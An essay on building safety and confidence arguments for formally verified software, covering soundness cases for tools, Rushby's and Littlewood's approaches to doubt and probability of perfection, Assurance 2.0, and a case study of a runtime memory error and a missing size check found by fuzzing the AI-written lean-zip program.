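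A sample entry for the verification tool OCRA shows why the technique and the tool need separate support. A report on the method is meant to justify the technique. OCRA has not been qualified, so the entry also calls for tests showing that it "will not incorrectly report a positive result". Another program translates models into OCRA's language, and it needs tests showing that the translation preserves their meaning. The sample contains only placeholders for the reports.

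Much of this work would be the same for every customer of a tool. Chapman, in *Soundness, Evidence and Discipline in High-Assurance Software*, therefore suggests that vendors publish a "soundness case" with four parts: the tool's assumptions, its history of defects and how the vendor corrected them, a reference to the underlying mathematics, and a lack of counter-evidence. This could supply most of the formalism and tool branches. The customer would still have to supply the specification and tool-use branches, because a vendor doesn't know what the customer will try to prove.

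Chapman proposes a test for vendors who can't prove their tool sound. When the tool reports that a program has no defects of a certain class, its users are treating it "as-if sound" if they no longer look for such defects in reviews and tests, or never find any.

A lack of known defects is good evidence only if people keep looking for them. Rocq's record, for example, looked much better before the AI-assisted search of 2026 than after it. A soundness case should therefore also describe who looked for counter-evidence and how hard they tried.

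### From a model to an aircraft

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, that no proof can guarantee what a running program will do. A proof concerns an abstract machine, which behaves as defined, and only observation can show whether a physical computer does the same. Fetzer was right that certainty about the abstract machine doesn't carry over to the physical one. But a proof still establishes what will happen if the physical machine matches the model, and engineers can then collect evidence that it does. Users of seL4 can start with its developers' list of assumptions.

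Rushby's argument is more useful for someone who has to write a safety case. A formal verification shows what follows from its premises, but the person writing a safety case must also justify those premises and show that the conclusion means what they need it to mean. For example, a proof might show that a system is safe with respect to every hazard on a list. The proof does not establish that the list is complete, and justifying that premise is a major part of the safety case.

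Rushby calls uncertainty about the reasoning "logic doubt" and uncertainty about the premises "epistemic doubt". In his view, verification tools can largely remove logic doubt, so reviewers should concentrate on epistemic doubt. The false proofs of 2026 make his claim about the tools harder to accept than it was in 2013, but experience in aviation supports his focus on epistemic doubt. According to *Logic and Epistemology* (Rushby, 2013), all software incidents in aviation arise where engineers turn requirements for the aircraft into requirements for its software.

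Rushby also suggests choosing premises that people can check more easily. For example, a simulation of a car's brakes contains equations for the exact rate of deceleration in given circumstances. The safety case may need only the maximum stopping distance, which engineers can judge more easily than the equations.

Bourdil, Jenn and Dal Zilio (2016), in *Building Confidence on Formal Verification Models*, recorded the steps between a design and a proof for a small autonomous rover. They write each claim as ⟨H; M; P⟩, meaning that the model M has the property P under the assumptions H. A tool could not check their original model directly, so they simplified the problem in steps and wrote a justification for each one:

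- **Formalise.** They replace informal design documents with formal statements. Only an expert's judgement supports this step.
- **Scope.** They leave out parts of the design that have no influence on P, which also rests on judgement.
- **Abstract.** They check P on a simpler model. This is valid if every run of the detailed model is also a run of the simpler one.
- **Split.** They prove P separately under assumptions H₁ and H₂, which together cover every case in H.

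In one abstraction, Bourdil and colleagues removed all timing from the rover's model, so they had to justify the claim that P depended only on the order of events. For the traffic light, this claim would hold for "the lights are never both green" but not for "no car waits longer than a minute", which depends on timing. They propose using the resulting tree as a separate confidence argument of the kind that Hawkins and colleagues describe.

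### Putting a number on the doubt

Safety engineers often have to estimate how likely a failure is. They can test software directly, but Rushby puts the practical limit at about one failure in 10,000 demands. To support that figure with 95% confidence, testers need about 30,000 runs without a failure, and the runs have to reflect how often each situation occurs in operation. For one failure in a billion demands, they would need about three billion such runs.

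Bev Littlewood proposed estimating something else, the probability that the software is perfect. Here "perfect" means that no situation in operation will ever make it fail. Software is either perfect, in which case its probability of failure is zero, or imperfect. So for a single demand:

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure given imperfect)

Suppose engineers think there is a 3% chance that the software is imperfect, and that imperfect software would fail once in 10,000 demands. They would then estimate the probability of failure on any one demand as 0.03 × 0.0001 = 0.000003, or three in a million.

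Rushby interprets the probability of perfection as a measure of confidence in the verification, so the confidence argument is the natural place to look for it. Here are some invented figures for the aileron proof:

| Branch | Chance that its claim is false |
|---|---|
| Formalism | 0.0001 |
| Tool | 0.0019 |
| Specification | 0.02 |
| Tool use | 0.008 |

The chance that at least one claim is false is no more than the sum, 0.03, even if the errors are related. The chance that the software is imperfect may be lower, because software can be correct even if its proof is not. With these figures, a perfect tool would reduce the estimate only from 3 to 2.8 failures in a million demands, while halving the doubt about the specification would reduce it to 2.

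However, the two factors in the formula may share a weakness. If testers calculate the expected results from the same wrong formula that the engineers proved, the software will pass every test, and the tests will not support the figure of one in 10,000.

Rushby sees the greatest use for this idea in systems with a backup. Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two programs to find how often both fail, because the same difficult situation may make both fail, as it did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A perfect backup works in every situation, so Rushby instead multiplies the chance that the main program fails by the chance that the backup is imperfect. If the main program fails once in 10,000 demands and a simple, proved backup has a 3% chance of being imperfect, both fail at most three times in a million demands.

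### Assurance 2.0

Rushby no longer relies on one such number. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that confidence in a safety case can't be reduced to a single measurement. Their method, Assurance 2.0, requires a sound argument before anyone may calculate probabilities. They intend these calculations mainly for less critical systems and for judging the doubts that remain.

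In Assurance 2.0, the smaller claims should logically imply the larger one where possible. An argument may contain only five kinds of step, such as dividing a claim into parts or replacing a claim about one model with a claim about another. Assurance 2.0 also separates "something measured" from "something useful". For the Swift, the measured claim would be that the provers reported a proof of every condition, and the useful claim would be that the autopilot computes the right aileron value.

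The step between them depends on a theory, here an account of why AutoCert's method works. Bloomfield and Rushby keep theories outside the argument, where specialists can develop and review them. A widely accepted theory can become in effect "pre-certified" and serve in many safety cases. The argument needs only a reference to the theory, along with claims that it suits this use and that the engineers applied it properly. For the aileron proof, most of the formalism branch would move out of the argument, while the specification and tool-use branches would stay.

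Reviewers can attach a defeater to any step and then investigate it. If the defeater turns out to be wrong, the record saves later reviewers from repeating the work. Some defeaters can't be resolved, such as the possibility that three parts fail in a system designed to survive two failures. The people writing the safety case must then estimate how likely and how serious the event is, and record whether they accept the risk.

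### Does formal logic improve a safety case?

Rushby has also tried writing the safety argument itself in formal logic, so that a program can check whether its steps follow logically. Each premise that depends on human judgement gets a marker, which becomes true only when a reviewer approves the supporting document.

Rushby tested the idea on a short example by Michael Holloway about a control system with three hazards. One paragraph of the example states that the developers built the software to the required "integrity levels", which are grades of care in development. When Rushby translated the example into the language of the prover PVS, he found that nothing connected this paragraph to the rest. Presumably the estimates for two of the hazards assumed reliable software, and the integrity levels were supposed to justify that assumption.

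Graydon doubts that formalising safety arguments is worthwhile. He surveyed 20 papers that propose it and found that few make explicit claims about the benefit and none supports such a claim with substantial evidence. A safety case also has to inform managers, operators and maintenance engineers throughout a system's life, and many of them can't read formal logic.

Graydon and Rushby disagree most clearly about arguments like this one:

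1. The team looked for hazards adequately.
2. The system controls every hazard the team found.
3. Therefore the system controls every hazard.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, since an adequate search can still miss a hazard. Replacing line 1 with "the team found every hazard" makes the argument logically valid. Graydon objects that this only moves the uncertainty from the reasoning to the premise. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the change for that reason, since it moves an unstated doubt into an explicit premise that people can challenge.

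Naming the doubt seems useful, but authors can do that in plain English. The case for formal logic is weaker. Greenwell's study shows that real safety cases contain fallacies, but not that a theorem prover would have caught them. Rushby himself wrote in 2010 that he didn't know whether faulty reasoning threatened real safety cases, and he called for experiments. Formal logic also can't cover everything. *Integration of formal proof into unified assurance cases with Isabelle/SACM* (Foster, Nemouchi and colleagues, 2021) points out that formal methods depend on models that people validate informally.

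### What separation can hide

A combined argument tends to grow without limit, because people include anything that might bear on safety. Separating the hazards from the doubts about evidence makes the hazard reasoning short enough for a pilot or an operator to follow. It also lets specialists review the tool and the next project reuse what they wrote. Hawkins and colleagues report clearer arguments and a smaller core safety argument from early use, but they give no measurements. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* extends this separation to arguments about a system in operation.

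Separating the safety argument from the confidence argument can also hide a common point of failure. Suppose the Swift's safety argument includes two protections against excessive roll: a correct aileron value and a program that limits it. Both have proofs, but the proofs come from the same theorem prover, and this fact appears only in the confidence argument. If the safety engineers read only the safety argument and the tool specialists read only the confidence argument, nobody may notice that a single bug in the prover could undermine both protections.

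Hawkins and colleagues foresaw this problem. They want authors to check the whole confidence argument for weaknesses that several lines of the safety argument share. But they accept that large projects may have to leave out confidence arguments for less important steps, and a shared weakness could lie in one of those steps.

Assurance 2.0 lets a team attach defeaters to the steps they threaten, which makes a doubt harder to overlook. Sometimes it is better to change the aircraft. If the team can't establish enough confidence in the prover, it can add a mechanical stop that keeps the ailerons within safe limits whatever the software does. The stop then appears in the safety argument, where everyone concerned with the hazard will see it.

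### Two defects in lean-zip

Gopinathan found a memory error in Lean's runtime by fuzzing lean-zip, a verified compression program. The fuzzing also exposed a defect of a different kind, so the results are a useful test of the four branches. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

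Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent running the tests wouldn't know that the code had been proved correct and give up early. As kirancodes reports, the agent ran lean-zip about 105.8 million times in roughly 19 hours and found no memory errors in its own code. The defects were elsewhere:

- **A memory error in Lean's runtime.** When a program asks for n bytes of storage, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes but allows the program to read far more data into them.
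- **A missing check in the archive reader.** The part of lean-zip that opens ZIP files believes whatever size the file states. A 156-byte file that claims to contain several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and stop. The ordinary program unzip checks the stated size first.

The runtime error belongs in the tool branch because it doesn't make the theorem false but can affect anyone who runs the compiled program. The tool branch for a Lean program therefore has to cover the runtime as well as the proof checker, something the draft for AutoCert did not have to do. The error affected every Lean program that stores data this way, so one entry in a soundness case for Lean could have alerted all their developers.

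The missing check belongs in the specification branch, because nobody had stated or proved anything about the archive reader. No soundness case for Lean could have revealed the omission, since it concerns what the project chose to prove. A company that cited the theorem as evidence that lean-zip handles ZIP files safely would also make a mistake in the tool-use branch, because the proof doesn't cover the archive reader.

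Suppose a ground station used lean-zip to unpack flight plans for a drone. The theorem would help address the hazard of a plan changing between packing and unpacking. It would not help if an attacker sent a malformed file to stop the ground station during a flight, because the theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed. If the safety engineers had listed this second hazard, they would have looked for evidence about malformed files and found none. The developers could then have added the missing check and proved that the archive reader never requests more compressed data than the file contains.
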